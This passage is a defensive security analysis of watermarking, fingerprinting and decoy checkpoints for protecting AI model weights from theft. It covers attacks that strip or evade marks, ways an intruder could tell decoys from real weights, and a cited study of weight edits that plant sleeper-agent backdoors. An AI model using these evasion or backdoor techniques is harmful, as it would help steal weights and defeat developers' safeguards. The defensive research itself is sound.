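Uchida and colleagues got their worst result in the layer with the fewest weights to hold the mark, and their best in the layer with the most. This is encouraging for large language models, which have far more weights to hold a mark. But adding a second mark is an obvious attack, and *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) cites the errors this causes as a weakness of Uchida and colleagues' scheme.

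Other schemes did worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. After one round of further training on medical text, 44 percent of the bits in a watermark called EmMark were correct, which is no better than guessing. Another watermark, ELLMark, had 84 percent correct. Unlike LineageMark, neither was designed for models that several people modify in turn.

Reduced precision is a particular concern because it makes the file smaller, which gives even a thief who knows nothing about the mark a reason to use it. *VertMark* (2026) found that reducing weights to four bits substantially weakened verification of its watermark in several settings. The text-generating models in that study also performed much worse afterward, so a thief would not have gained much. Better compression methods do less harm to the model. Brown and colleagues compressed unmarked models to little more than one bit per weight and then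 retrained them, but none of these tests used that combination.

Most of the evidence on whether watermarks survive changes to a model comes from people proposing a new watermark. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fine-tuning, reduced precision and pruning often erase conventional watermarks, but reports that its own survives. *SEAL* (2025) reports that, after a similar range of attacks, an average of only 0.95 percent of its watermark's bits were wrong when the owner could inspect the weights. Researchers who choose both the watermark and the attacks will tend to find that the watermark survives, so their results should carry less weight than tests by people trying to break it.

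Decoys that don't have to work are much easier to mark than real models. If a decoy consists of random numbers, the developer can generate them from a secret starting value, or seed, and the whole file then acts as the mark. Anyone with the seed can recreate the file and compare it with a suspect copy. Even if a thief compresses the file so heavily that only the sign of each number remains, all the signs will still match the original, whereas about half would match in an unrelated file.

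### Secret prompts with fixed answers

The developer usually needs the weight file to read a watermark in it, but a thief can sell access to a stolen model over the internet without handing over the file. Behavioural fingerprints are meant for this situation. The developer trains the model to give a fixed answer to a secret prompt, such as "Forty brass buttons" in reply to "What did the heron leave at platform nine?", and can then put that prompt to a suspect service. No other model is likely to give the same answer, and using several such pairs makes a coincidence very unlikely.

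A behavioural fingerprint only works if the decoy runs, which rules out a file of random numbers. An open-weight model under a false name could carry a fingerprint, but the developer would have to add it. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) instead finds distinctive behaviour that a model already has, without changing the weights. That is attractive for a real flagship, but on a renamed public model it would match the public original and every downloaded copy, so it could not distinguish a stolen decoy from any other copy.

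Fixed answers are also fragile. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Bits to Beliefs* that fine-tuning, pruning, reduced precision and merging with other models can easily disrupt them, and that even a change to the standing instructions the thief's service gives the model can do so. Hong and colleagues spread the evidence over many natural-looking yes-or-no questions, so the owner can recover the signature when some answers change. Their fingerprint survived all of these modifications on three open-weight models.

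Deliberate removal is a more serious problem. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) attacked existing fingerprints by exploiting how they work, instead of just modifying the model and checking what was left. If the owner expects an exact phrase, the thief's service can reword its answers. If the secret prompts look like nonsense, the service can refuse to answer them. A memorised answer may come out with suspiciously high confidence. For most existing methods, these attacks almost always defeated verification, with little loss in the model's usefulness.

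Using a fingerprint can also ruin it. *iSeal* (2025) points out that the developer may have to reveal at least one secret prompt and its answer to prove ownership in court. The thief, or an accomplice, can then train the model to forget that pair or work out how the developer made the others. A developer should therefore insert many pairs and reveal as few as possible. Extra pairs don't help against a government agency that steals a model and uses it only on its own network, because outsiders can't send it prompts.

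### A different mark for each copy

A mark that is the same in every copy shows that a model belongs to the developer, but not how it got out. In both leaks that RAND counted, many people had legitimate copies. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*). Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access. If each recipient's copy had carried a different mark, the developers could have checked which one had leaked.

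Uchida and colleagues proposed this use in 2017, with a separate round of further training for each recipient, which takes a lot of computing if there are hundreds. Liu and colleagues instead train a set of small add-ons once and give each recipient a different combination. Their scheme is for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. A secret phrase makes the router choose unusual parts, and those choices spell out the recipient's code. A code with eight positions and six possible symbols at each needs 48 add-ons and allows about 1.7 million combinations. The scheme uses only a selected set of these, partly to protect against recipients who work together.

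When each recipient gets a different mark instead of a shared one, two recipients can compare their files, and wherever the numbers differ, they have probably found part of a mark. They can then average the two versions to blur both marks. Liu and colleagues use Tardos codes, which are designed so that a mixture still points to at least one of the people who made it, as long as no more than a chosen number of recipients cooperate. On five models, they traced copies with up to 100 percent accuracy when they could inspect the weights, and at least 98.8 percent when they could only query the model.

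Those results assume that the thief has limited computing resources, which describes a company selling pirated models better than a state intelligence service. They also assume that the original, unmarked weights stay secret. An intruder inside the developer might well take the original instead of a customer's copy, and then there would be no code to read.

Giving each copy its own mark is easier for copies sent to customers than for those on a developer's own servers. Servers check a list of approved fingerprints, which would need an entry for every marked internal copy. Backups and automatic duplicates also have the same mark as the file they came from. The developer could limit the work by marking each storage location separately and treating all duplicates from that location as one group.

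### False accusations

A match is weaker evidence of theft if innocent copies often appear to match too. Zhang and colleagues accept a match if at least 75 percent of the bits are correct. With a 32-bit mark, a wrong key should pass by chance about 0.35 percent of the time. They tried 200 combinations of wrong key and mark, and one passed. With ELLMark, 176 of 200 passed, or 88 percent. These figures come from a test on one small model that already contained four marks, so they don't give a general error rate for either scheme. But they do show that a developer has to try many wrong keys as well as recover the right mark with the right key.

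If a developer has given out 1,000 copies and checks a leaked model against every key, a false-match rate of 0.35 percent would implicate three or four innocent recipients. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but might miss a mark that the thief had damaged. A longer mark is the better solution, and Zhang and colleagues recovered every bit of a 512-bit mark.

A correct match may still lead to the wrong person. It identifies the copy that leaked, but its recipient may have been the victim of a break-in. Someone inside the developer with access to the keys could also put a colleague's mark on a stolen file. A developer that wants to use marks as evidence should keep the keys away from people who can copy the weights. It should also deposit a dated record of the keys with an outside party, because a thief can add their own mark and claim to be the owner.

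### Can a thief find the mark?

Recent work on malicious models suggests that a thief might find some marks without the key. Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026, *Lazarus, veni foras*) changed fewer than ten neurons to make a model issue a harmful command whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The technique is close to a behavioural fingerprint, which also makes a model respond to a secret cue with a fixed output.

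AI agents then examined 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean ones, one at a time, to judge whether anyone had tampered with them. The agents had up to two hours per checkpoint and could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no clean version for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of the edited checkpoints and one clean one, but declined to give a verdict on any of the other 102 clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent of the edited checkpoints, wrongly called 41 percent of them clean, and flagged two clean ones. In a separate test, a simpler detector, built partly from what the agents had looked for, found 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones.

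All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and used one family of edits. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, argued in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that catching experimental changes doesn't prove a scanner would catch an attacker who designed around it. The same doubt applies to a thief's scan for marks, because a developer could design its marks to avoid known scanners. Removing an edit cleanly is also harder than finding it, and Zeng and colleagues did not establish whether pruning would work.

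The type of mark probably matters more than the choice of scanner. Zeng and colleagues' edits change a few neurons a lot, whereas ordinary further training changes many weights a little, so a watermark that changes thousands of weights slightly should be harder to spot. Uchida and colleagues found that their random key hardly altered the distribution of the weights, while two simpler keys, which used only one or two weights per bit, distorted it visibly.

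Fingerprints added by training may leave other traces. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for hidden triggers. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it doesn't need to know the trigger and relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data and on unusual patterns in their attention layers. Nobody seems to have reported using it on ownership fingerprints, but these also depend on memorised responses to unusual text.

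If a decoy is based on a public model, a thief who recognises the original can download it and subtract its weights from the decoy's. This isolates the mark if the developer changed nothing else. Further training would hide the mark among many other changes.

### What marks add to an exercise

A planned exercise avoids many of these difficulties, because the testers have no reason to remove a mark and the control group knows where to look for the copy. The most basic use of the checkpoint is to prove that the testers took the intended file. They could send the control group its SHA-256 fingerprint, but storage systems often display this beside the file, so the testers might have it without having copied anything. It is safer for the control group to issue a random number after the theft, which the testers add to the end of their copy before computing a new fingerprint. This calculation requires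 access to the whole file. The testers should do it on their own machine while somebody from the control group watches, since they could otherwise run it on the developer's server and never move the file.

This check fails if the testers compress the checkpoint before taking it out, as a real thief might. The control group can then look for the watermark, or compare the weights directly if the decoy consists of numbers generated from a secret seed.

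Marking each decoy differently can also reveal where the testers got their copy. For example, the developer might put one decoy in the training storage, another on the servers that run the model, and a third in a backup. Testers may not know which one a script copied, especially if an AI agent did the work. The control group can identify the source from the mark and compare it with what the defenders reported.

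Marks also help confirm that the testers have deleted their copies. The control group can search the testers' computers and cloud accounts for the original fingerprint, and check any other very large files for the watermark in case somebody converted the decoy to another format. This confirms deletion only in the places searched. A canary that contacts the developer when loaded adds a little reassurance, but a lack of contact may only mean that nobody has loaded a remaining copy. If a forgotten copy appears on a download site a year later, the developer can use a mark unique to that exercise to establish that the file is a decoy and was taken by the testers, not an unknown intruder.

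## Could an intruder tell a decoy checkpoint from the real one?

An intruder who has enough time with the file can usually tell a decoy checkpoint from the real one. Someone who has copied a whole checkpoint can run the model and see how good it is, and no cheap decoy will perform like a leading model. Earlier in the theft, a good fake can look identical to the real file in a folder listing, and opening it to learn more may set off an alarm.

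Nobody seems to have tested directly whether an intruder could tell a decoy checkpoint from the real one. The available evidence comes from research on how training changes weights and on fake passwords, servers and cloud keys.

### How to measure whether decoys blend in

The most useful measure comes from work on honeywords, which are false passwords that a website stores beside each user's real one. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) describes an attacker who steals a site's password file, cracks it and finds 20 passwords for each account, only one of which is real. Trying any of the others sets off an alarm.

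They defined the security of such a scheme through a game. The attacker sees all *k* passwords for an account and either picks one or declines to play. Let *z* be the chance that an attacker who picks one has found the real password. The scheme is ε-flat if ε is the highest *z* that any attacker can achieve:

ε = max *z*, and ε ≥ 1/k

A thief who picks at random from k passwords succeeds 1/k of the time, so ε can't be lower than that. A scheme that reaches 1/k is perfectly flat, which means 5 percent for 20 passwords. Likewise, a set of one real checkpoint and nine decoys is perfectly flat when no thief can find the real one more than 10 percent of the time. With a single decoy, the limit is 50 percent, which Bowen and colleagues used to define a perfectly believable document.

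How well decoys hide the real checkpoint depends on the best possible attacker, so a developer can't judge it by whether the decoys look convincing. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) used 104 million real passwords to test the four main methods Juels and Rivest suggested for generating decoy passwords. A basic attacker with one guess should have found the real password 5 percent of the time but succeeded 29 to 33 percent of the time. Better statistical models of how people choose passwords raised this to 34 to 49 percent. An attacker who also knew personal details such as the user's name and birthday succeeded 57 to 68 percent of the time.

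The methods for making decoy passwords failed because they changed parts of the real password at random, and people don't choose passwords at random. If a list contains "liverpool1892" and "liverpool4607", the real one is probably the first, because the football club was founded in 1892. Fake weights made of random numbers have a similar problem, because they lack the patterns that training leaves.

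A decoy is more convincing if it comes from the same process as the original. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, found that when a password manager had generated the real password, only decoys from the same generator were deceptive enough. The corresponding process for weights is a training run, which suggests, though only by analogy, that trained decoys would be more convincing than ones assembled from statistics.

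Someone trying passwords has to choose one, but a thief with enough time and bandwidth can copy all ten checkpoints and work out later which is real. Flatness therefore matters most when each extra file burdens the thief, for example by adding days of slow copying or another chance of being noticed.

### How much a single check tells the thief

Suppose a thief finds ten checkpoints and knows that one is real. The thief has a quick check, perhaps on the file's size and dates, that the real file passes 95 percent of the time and a decoy passes 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented. Before any check, each file has a 10 percent chance of being the real one. If a file passes, the chance becomes:

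(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275 ≈ 35%

The file is still probably a decoy, because there are nine decoys and on average almost two of them pass. If the file also passes a second check that is just as accurate and independent of the first, the chance rises to:

(0.10 × 0.95²) / (0.10 × 0.95² + 0.90 × 0.20²) ≈ 0.090 / 0.126 ≈ 71%

Passing a third check would raise the probability that a file is the real one to about 92 percent. Two or three mediocre checks are therefore enough to undo much of the protection, even though decoys pass each one a fifth of the time. Requiring more passes would also make the thief more likely to reject the real file, which would happen about 10 percent of the time with two checks and 14 percent with three.

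By the same numbers, a thief who runs one check on all ten files and picks at random among those that pass finds the real one about 42 percent of the time. The set is therefore at best 42-percent flat, compared with the ideal of 10 percent.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the checks are independent. If a decoy passes a check on the weights in its fifth layer because it is a genuine trained model under a false name, it will pass the same check on the sixth layer too, so the thief learns almost nothing from the second check. A thief learns more by combining different sorts of clue, such as the file's contents and the list of programs that read it.

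### What a decoy has to match

The table lists the main clues in the order a thief is likely to get them. Storage and processor costs use the prices assumed earlier for a 2.1-terabyte model, and the labour estimates are rough.

| Clue | Decoys that fail | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reading the file** | | |
| Name, date and folder | Files with tempting or out-of-pattern names | An hour of care, repeated with each new model |
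| Size | Empty files and small models | About $42 a month |
| Who else reads it | Any decoy that no job uses | A scheduled job on an ordinary server |
| Whether a running service uses it | Any decoy that answers no requests | About $17,500 a month on eight processors |
| **After reading a small part** | | |
| Header and layer shapes | Random bytes, and renamed public models | A day's work, but much more to disguise a public model |
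| Spread of the numbers | Random bytes and simple random numbers | A few hours, using a public model's numbers |
| Singular values | Any numbers drawn independently or shuffled | A few days, or nothing extra if the decoy is a trained model |
| **After copying all of it** | | |
| Whether the model runs | Anything that nobody trained | A download, or a small training run |
| How capable it is | Everything weaker than the real model | Roughly the cost of the real model |

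### Before opening the file

A decoy's name is the easiest clue to match to the real thing. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a free tool that reads the names of a customer's storage folders, databases and stored secrets on Amazon's cloud. It uses Google's Gemini model to suggest decoys with similar names, plus some more enticing ones. The customer can edit the list before creating the decoys, which typically cost less than ten dollars a month.

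Thinkst says in a footnote that it doesn't think canaries generally need to blend in, and that it matched the names because doing so "seemed like a fun challenge". Thinkst has a commercial interest in canaries, but its argument is reasonable for passwords and keys. They take seconds to try and could give access to everything, so an attacker has little reason to be selective. A checkpoint takes hours or weeks to copy, so a thief has more reason to check the label first.

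Few people outside a company know how large its unreleased model is, so most outsiders would accept a decoy of any plausible size. But an intruder who has read the deployment settings can work out the real model's size from the number of layers, and would notice a file that was 3 percent too small.

Access records are harder to fake. An intruder with an administrator's view of the storage system may be able to see that forty servers read one checkpoint this morning and that nobody has read another since March. Juels and Rivest noticed a similar weakness in the older practice of planting fake accounts, which an attacker may recognise from their usernames. A nightly job that reads the decoy gives it an access history, but not one like that of a model in public use, which many servers load whenever they restart.

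The hardest outward sign to fake is a working service. A developer could run the decoy around the clock, but matching a real flagship would also take believable traffic and hundreds or thousands of processors. A decoy is much easier to disguise as a model that wouldn't be in service yet, such as one that finished training last week.

An intruder who has broken into a server that answers customers' requests doesn't need to compare files. They already know which model the server is running, and can find the weights in its memory or follow its settings to the file. A decoy stored elsewhere won't distract them, however realistic it is.

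### After reading a few megabytes

Cloud storage lets a user request part of a file, so a thief can read a checkpoint's header without copying the weights. A decoy made of random bytes fails this check because it has no valid header. A renamed public model has a valid header, but its layer shapes may give it away, even after further training, which changes the weights but not the shapes. If a supposedly secret model has the same number of layers, width and vocabulary size as Mistral Large 4, a thief can guess where it came from.

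A developer could change the shapes of a model's weight matrices without changing its answers. *MIMOSANET* (Szentannai, Al-Afandi and Horváth, 2019) showed how to widen a layer by splitting one artificial neuron into two that together do the same work. The researchers wanted to make a stolen network impossible to modify, so they chose extreme values for the new weights. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, changing the weights by less than 1 percent cut accuracy from 98 percent to about 10 percent, the same as guessing. A decoy would need a less fragile version, which nobody seems to have tried on a language model.

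They also warned that such changes can be easy to spot. An attacker will notice if two neurons have identical weights, and neurons split from the same original share the same bias, a constant that each neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. The warning applies to any decoy that a developer pads with copied material. A fake made by repeating one good layer 60 times would look realistic at first, but comparing two of its layers would expose it.

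Next, the thief can look at the weights' values. One matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes up 34 megabytes, about a 60,000th of a 2.1-terabyte model. The simplest check is how the values are distributed. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve can match the average and spread of real weights but include too few extreme values. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted 883,337 weights more than four standard deviations from zero across one set of 32 such matrices from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. That is about 27,600 per matrix, compared with about 1,060 for a bell curve.

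A developer can make a realistic decoy by thoroughly shuffling the weights of a public model. The shuffled file keeps that model's exact distribution of values, including the extreme ones, and contains nothing secret. It also compresses realistically with an ordinary compression program, which relies mainly on how often each value occurs. But shuffling destroys the relationships between weights, which help lossy compression. Brown and colleagues found that training a small model to weaken these relationships made it 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

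Singular values are a more direct test of those relationships. A matrix of weights turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches lists that point in different directions. For a large matrix of independent random numbers, a result called the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts the range of the singular values from the size of the matrix and the spread of its numbers. With *m* rows, *n* columns (*m* no larger than *n*) and a standard deviation of σ, they lie between:

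σ√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n (1 + √(m/n))

The singular values of a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.01 should fall between 0 and 1.28, so a singular value of 5 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. *SETOL* (2025) explains that this range has sharp edges and that the essential feature of such random matrices is that their entries are uncorrelated. Weights are typically uncorrelated before training.

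Training moves some singular values outside the range predicted for a random matrix, but not in every part of a model. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the singular values of three language models with that range. In each model, the query matrices, which help decide which earlier words to pay attention to, had singular values well outside it. The attention-output matrices, which pass on the results, stayed much closer to it, and the one examined in the tenth block of a model called Pythia had all its singular values within it. A thief who tested only that matrix would conclude that a genuine model was fake.

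Dewage and colleagues appear to contradict this, but their cut-off seems to explain most of the difference. They analysed 11 models and reported that in LLaMA-3-8B, about 1,490 of the 4,096 singular values in each attention-output matrix were too large to be random. They estimated the random part of each matrix from its median singular value. With the standard formula, their method puts the cut-off for a square matrix at twice the median of the squared singular values. In a matrix of pure noise, about 31 percent of the squared values, or roughly 1,290 of 4,096, would exceed that. Only the excess over this number is evidence of training, so a thief who used their cut-off would find a lot of apparent structure in a file of random numbers.

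Their other experiment shows that the large singular values matter to a working model. Removing all those above the cut-off from the attention layers of Mistral-7B lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 62.7 to 26.9 percent, close to guessing. But removing 7,013 smaller singular values from LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, which carry the content that attention passes along, also lowered its score, from 66.0 to 25.4 percent. A model's abilities depend on more than its largest singular values, so a fake with the right singular values would pass this check and still not work.

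A developer can make such a fake by combining the singular values of a public model's matrices with random directions. But the fake must also match other patterns. Every layer of a language model reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, and some positions in the list stand out in many layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, Dewage and colleagues found that the attention output weights for position 1,512 were unusually large in all 32 layers. Layers fabricated one at a time won't share a pattern like this unless the developer builds it in. An intruder can check for it by reading one matrix per layer, about a gigabyte in total.

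At some point it is cheaper for the developer to use a model that has really been trained. Even brief training helps. Staats and colleagues found that after 1,000 updates in Pythia, the strongest directions in every type of matrix already lined up with patterns in the data passing through the model. In a late layer, though, the value matrix was still developing large singular values between 50,000 updates and the end of training at 143,000. A model with a hundredth of the usual training would probably look trained at a glance, but a specialist would probably notice that it was undertrained.

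These statistics can separate trained weights from untrained ones, but they don't identify the model. A renamed public model passes every statistical check because its weights were really trained. An intruder can expose it only by recognising its tensor shapes, comparing it with the original, or testing what it can do.

### After copying the whole file

An intruder who runs the model can spot any decoy that can't give sensible answers. If the decoy is a good public model, the intruder must judge whether it is better than the models anyone can download. If the real model is already available to customers, the intruder can put the same questions to both and compare the answers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the developer's service may add instructions and filters, but a large gap in ability would be hard to miss. An unreleased model has no public service to compare with, which is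 another reason to present a decoy as an unreleased model.

A decoy checkpoint that behaves like the real model under testing is expensive to make, and an intruder can test a stolen model more easily than a stolen password vault. *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, describes vaults that open to a believable set of false passwords when somebody enters a wrong master password. An attacker with a stolen vault can't tell offline whether a guess was right and has to try the passwords on real websites, where somebody may notice. But a thief can test a stolen model on a machine with no network connection for as long as the hardware is available.

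If the developer encrypts the decoys as well as the real weights, a thief can't check the contents of any file until they get a key, and has only outward clues to go on. Juels and Rivest suggested a similar defense for passwords. They proposed adding a few honeywords too strong to crack, so that an attacker couldn't be sure whether the real password was among the uncracked ones. If the decoys and the real file have different keys, the records of who uses which key are another clue.

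### How people have unmasked other decoys

Decoy servers, or honeypots, have often failed because they ran different software from the systems they imitated. A simple honeypot uses a general-purpose library to handle connections, and the library responds to unusual messages slightly differently from the real program. In *Bitter Harvest* (2018), Alexander Vetterl and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge used these differences to recognise honeypots with a single packet of data. They scanned the internet and found 7,605 honeypots, built with nine honeypot programs.

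An intruder may be able to identify a decoy checkpoint from traces left by the program that saved it, such as the order of the layers and the notes in the header. If the company's training system always splits a model into five-gigabyte pieces and the decoy has ten-gigabyte pieces, the intruder can tell that someone made it by hand. The developer can avoid this by saving the decoy with the same version of the software it uses for real checkpoints, a simple step that is easy to forget.

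Planted cloud keys have failed in a different way, because some can be recognised without being used. Thinkst runs a free service that gives out working keys to Amazon's cloud that have no permissions, and alerts the owner when somebody uses one. Researchers showed in October 2023 that the identifier on an Amazon key encodes the number of the account that issued it. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) reports that Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sampled about 500 of the canary keys in public code and found that they came from only about half a dozen accounts. The company's free scanning tool now compares any key it finds with a list of those accounts, without contacting Amazon.

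Ayrey defended the release by arguing that attackers would have worked this out anyway, and that honest staff also need to scan for stray keys without setting off alarms. The method doesn't detect canaries from Thinkst's paid service or from companies that run the software themselves. The trap was weak because thousands of customers had decoys from the same few accounts, so recognising one helped an attacker recognise the rest.

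Companies that issue their own decoys avoid the shared list, but an intruder may still be able to spot the decoys. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* points out that an attacker can check whether a key's account matches that of other keys nearby, or appears anywhere else in the company's systems. A single long-lasting key on a laptop full of short-lived ones might also look like a probable trap. Tracebit sells decoys too, but these comparisons need no special tools and apply easily to checkpoints.

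An intruder could look for clues in which account owns the storage, which employee or program created the file, and which key encrypts it. If a security engineer uploaded the decoy from a laptop, the file's metadata may show it. The decoy should therefore come from the account that saves real checkpoints. This takes little effort, but a few people on the training team have to know about the exercise.

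Tracebit also recommends replacing decoys regularly and automatically, instead of placing a few by hand and leaving them. Decoy checkpoints become outdated faster than most files because developers keep releasing new models. A decoy that passed for a secret model last spring may no longer resemble anything the company would want to protect.

### Outsiders and insiders

All these clues are more useful to someone who knows what to expect. An outsider who has just broken in may not know how many models the company has, what staff call them or how large they are. An engineer on the flagship project knows all of this, can check which version is in service and can ask a colleague about an unfamiliar folder, so a fake version of the flagship is unlikely to fool them for long.

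In Wang and colleagues' figures for passwords, knowing a few personal details about the user roughly doubled the basic attacker's success. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who has seen several of a user's passwords from other sites may know more about how that user's password manager creates them than the website, which has to imitate it from a single example. Similarly, an insider who has handled dozens of the company's checkpoints could know its habits better than the security team that makes the decoy. The developer can reduce this advantage by having the training team build the decoy, but then more people would know about the decoy.

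An outsider who stays in the network for months can read internal documents, messages and deployment settings, and so learn much of what an employee knows. When judging whether a decoy is convincing, the developer should therefore assume that the intruder has had time to learn this.

Employees know least about other people's projects, so a decoy aimed at insiders works better as a small, restricted experiment than as a copy of the flagship model. It needs supporting details such as a project name, a few documents and a plausible owner who will answer questions about it. An insider who can read the list of decoys can simply look them up. For that reason, Juels and Rivest's scheme, which stores decoy passwords called honeywords alongside the real one, keeps the record of which password is real on a separate, hardened computer. They designed it so that an attacker who stole this record would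 be no better off than if the site had never used honeywords. Likewise, an attacker who steals a list of decoy checkpoints is no better off than if there were no decoys, provided that the list doesn't reveal where the real weights are or how to reach them.

### When recognition matters

Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) argues that an attacker's ability to identify a canary AWS key matters only if the attacker can do so without triggering it. Attackers could once do this through a few Amazon interfaces that revealed the key's account in an error message and left no entry in the customer's logs. By 2022 Thinkst knew of no such interface, but thought Amazon might add one by accident.

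Thinkst uses a second record to detect intruders who test a key without appearing in the ordinary log. Amazon can produce a report showing when each key was last used. Thinkst checks this report regularly and raises an alert if a key's last use is more recent than the log suggests. The report is available only every four hours and doesn't give the intruder's address. Ayrey's later method avoids both records because it never uses the key.

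An intruder can sometimes inspect a canary checkpoint without setting off its alarm. Listing file names and sizes usually triggers no alert, or is so common that nobody would respond to one. Reading the file's header should set off the alarm, but only if the system records the read. Tracebit notes that Amazon's main log leaves out reads of stored files unless the customer turns that feature on. The intruder can also examine a backup copy that has no alarm, or take a disk image and study it elsewhere.

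Suppose the nine decoys in the earlier ten-checkpoint example are canaries. If the check that raised the thief's odds to 35 percent involves reading part of each file, the thief has opened all nine before knowing which checkpoint is real. If the check uses only names, dates and access records, it may not set off any of them. A developer with limited time should therefore work on these outward clues, most of which are easy to match. Fine details of the weights matter less in a canary, since the thief can see them only by opening the file.

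A decoy can be useful even if it isn't indistinguishable from the real checkpoint. Juels and Rivest argued that even a 25 percent chance of catching an attacker who tries a stolen password could be enough to reveal a large-scale theft, because the attacker will want to use many passwords. A thief after one checkpoint may make only a single attempt, so the same 25 percent would protect the weights much less well. However, the thief has to judge every file, and checking takes time inside a network where other alarms may go off. There is some evidence that imperfect decoys catch intruders. Thinkst reports that its canaries detected a breach at the software company Grafana, although a company is more likely to publicise a catch than a miss.

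It matters less whether testers recognize a decoy when it is their target in an exercise. A matched decoy has no alarm of its own, so opening it adds no risk for the testers, and the control group can tell them which file to take. Weight statistics therefore hardly matter, and random numbers may work as well as a trained model. Realistic contents are important only if the exercise also tests whether a thief can find the right file, or if the defenders' tools inspect the contents of data leaving the network.

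## How often do decoys fool skilled people and AI agents in experiments?

Decoys fooled most of the people and AI models in published experiments, but those decoys were fake computers, files, passwords and cloud secrets, not model checkpoints. In one experiment, 60 professional testers spent a day on networks containing decoys, and only one correctly identified any. In a questionnaire, AI models chose to attack planted bait 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. The two studies measured different things, and neither shows what a thief would do with a file that takes hours to copy.

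### Professional testers among decoys

The most detailed evidence on skilled people comes from an experiment with over 130 professional testers, described in *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues). The experiment separately varied whether a network contained decoys and whether the testers were warned about them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of the testers.

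Each tester had one day and a private copy of a simulated company network with 50 real computers. The researchers told them to act as an organised hacking group that already had a foothold and wanted to collect as much information as possible without spoiling later operations. For about half of the testers, the researchers added 50 decoy computers, which answered network scans almost exactly as real ones would, but every attack on them failed. About half of the testers, some with decoys and some without, also read the sentence "There may be deception on the network."

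The table compares the four groups. EternalBlue is a well-known attack on Windows file sharing, which the researchers deliberately left possible on several machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported per tester | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue alerts from real machines, per tester | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
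| Average minutes to the first decoy alert | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

On the networks with decoys, 52 percent of the commands that named a machine named a decoy. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is about what random choice would produce. The one tester who identified any decoys also mistook several real machines for decoys.

Every tester on a network with decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. This doesn't show that the decoys fooled them all, because the most sensitive alert fired when a single packet reached a decoy. An ordinary scan of the whole network was enough to set it off. Trying to log in to a decoy is better evidence that a tester thought it was real.

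Ferguson-Walter and colleagues concluded that decoys still work, and may even work better, when the attacker knows about them. Warned testers set off more decoy alerts in total than unwarned testers and aimed Metasploit, a common attack tool, at twice as many decoys. The researchers think the warned testers went looking for the deception. But warned testers were half as likely to try logging in to a decoy. The researchers interpret this as another sign of slower progress, although the warning may have kept some testers away. The lower login rate matters for a canary checkpoint because reading a file is more like logging in than like scanning.

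The evidence on theft is weaker. Thirteen testers on networks without decoys took valuable files, compared with six on networks with them. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the researchers call it significant in the paper's discussion section. They also left out non-significant comparisons between groups for lack of space, which may make the pattern look more consistent than it was.

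The warning had no statistically significant effect on testers whose network contained no decoys, but some of them still blamed decoys for their failures. One complained of spending most of the day on "rabbit holes that led me nowhere". The researchers point out other limits. More than half of the testers said a typical job takes a week or longer, and nobody faced consequences for getting caught. The decoys were also simple, and the researchers expect better ones to have a larger effect.

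In the Tularosa study, the testers decided for themselves what was worth taking. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues gave participants a specific exfiltration task on a virtual network and put the deception on the computers themselves. They found that the deception was effective at preventing participants from completing the task and left them more confused and surprised. The participants were computer specialists, according to Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. Of the experiments on people described here, this one is the closest to an attempt to steal a particular checkpoint.

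### Asking people which files they would attack

Live experiments are slow and expensive, so Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Honeyquest*, designed a questionnaire to measure how tempting different traps are. They showed 47 people 174 short pieces of text that an intruder might see, such as folder listings and web traffic. Of the texts, 80 were harmless, 23 contained a real weakness and 71 contained a planted trap.

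Participants could mark any line as something they would attack or as a trap they would avoid, and number their choices in order. In one example, a folder listing contains ordinary files and a planted one called "keys.json". Marking the planted file for attack counts as falling for the trap, marking it as a trap counts as recognising it, and ignoring it counts as neither.

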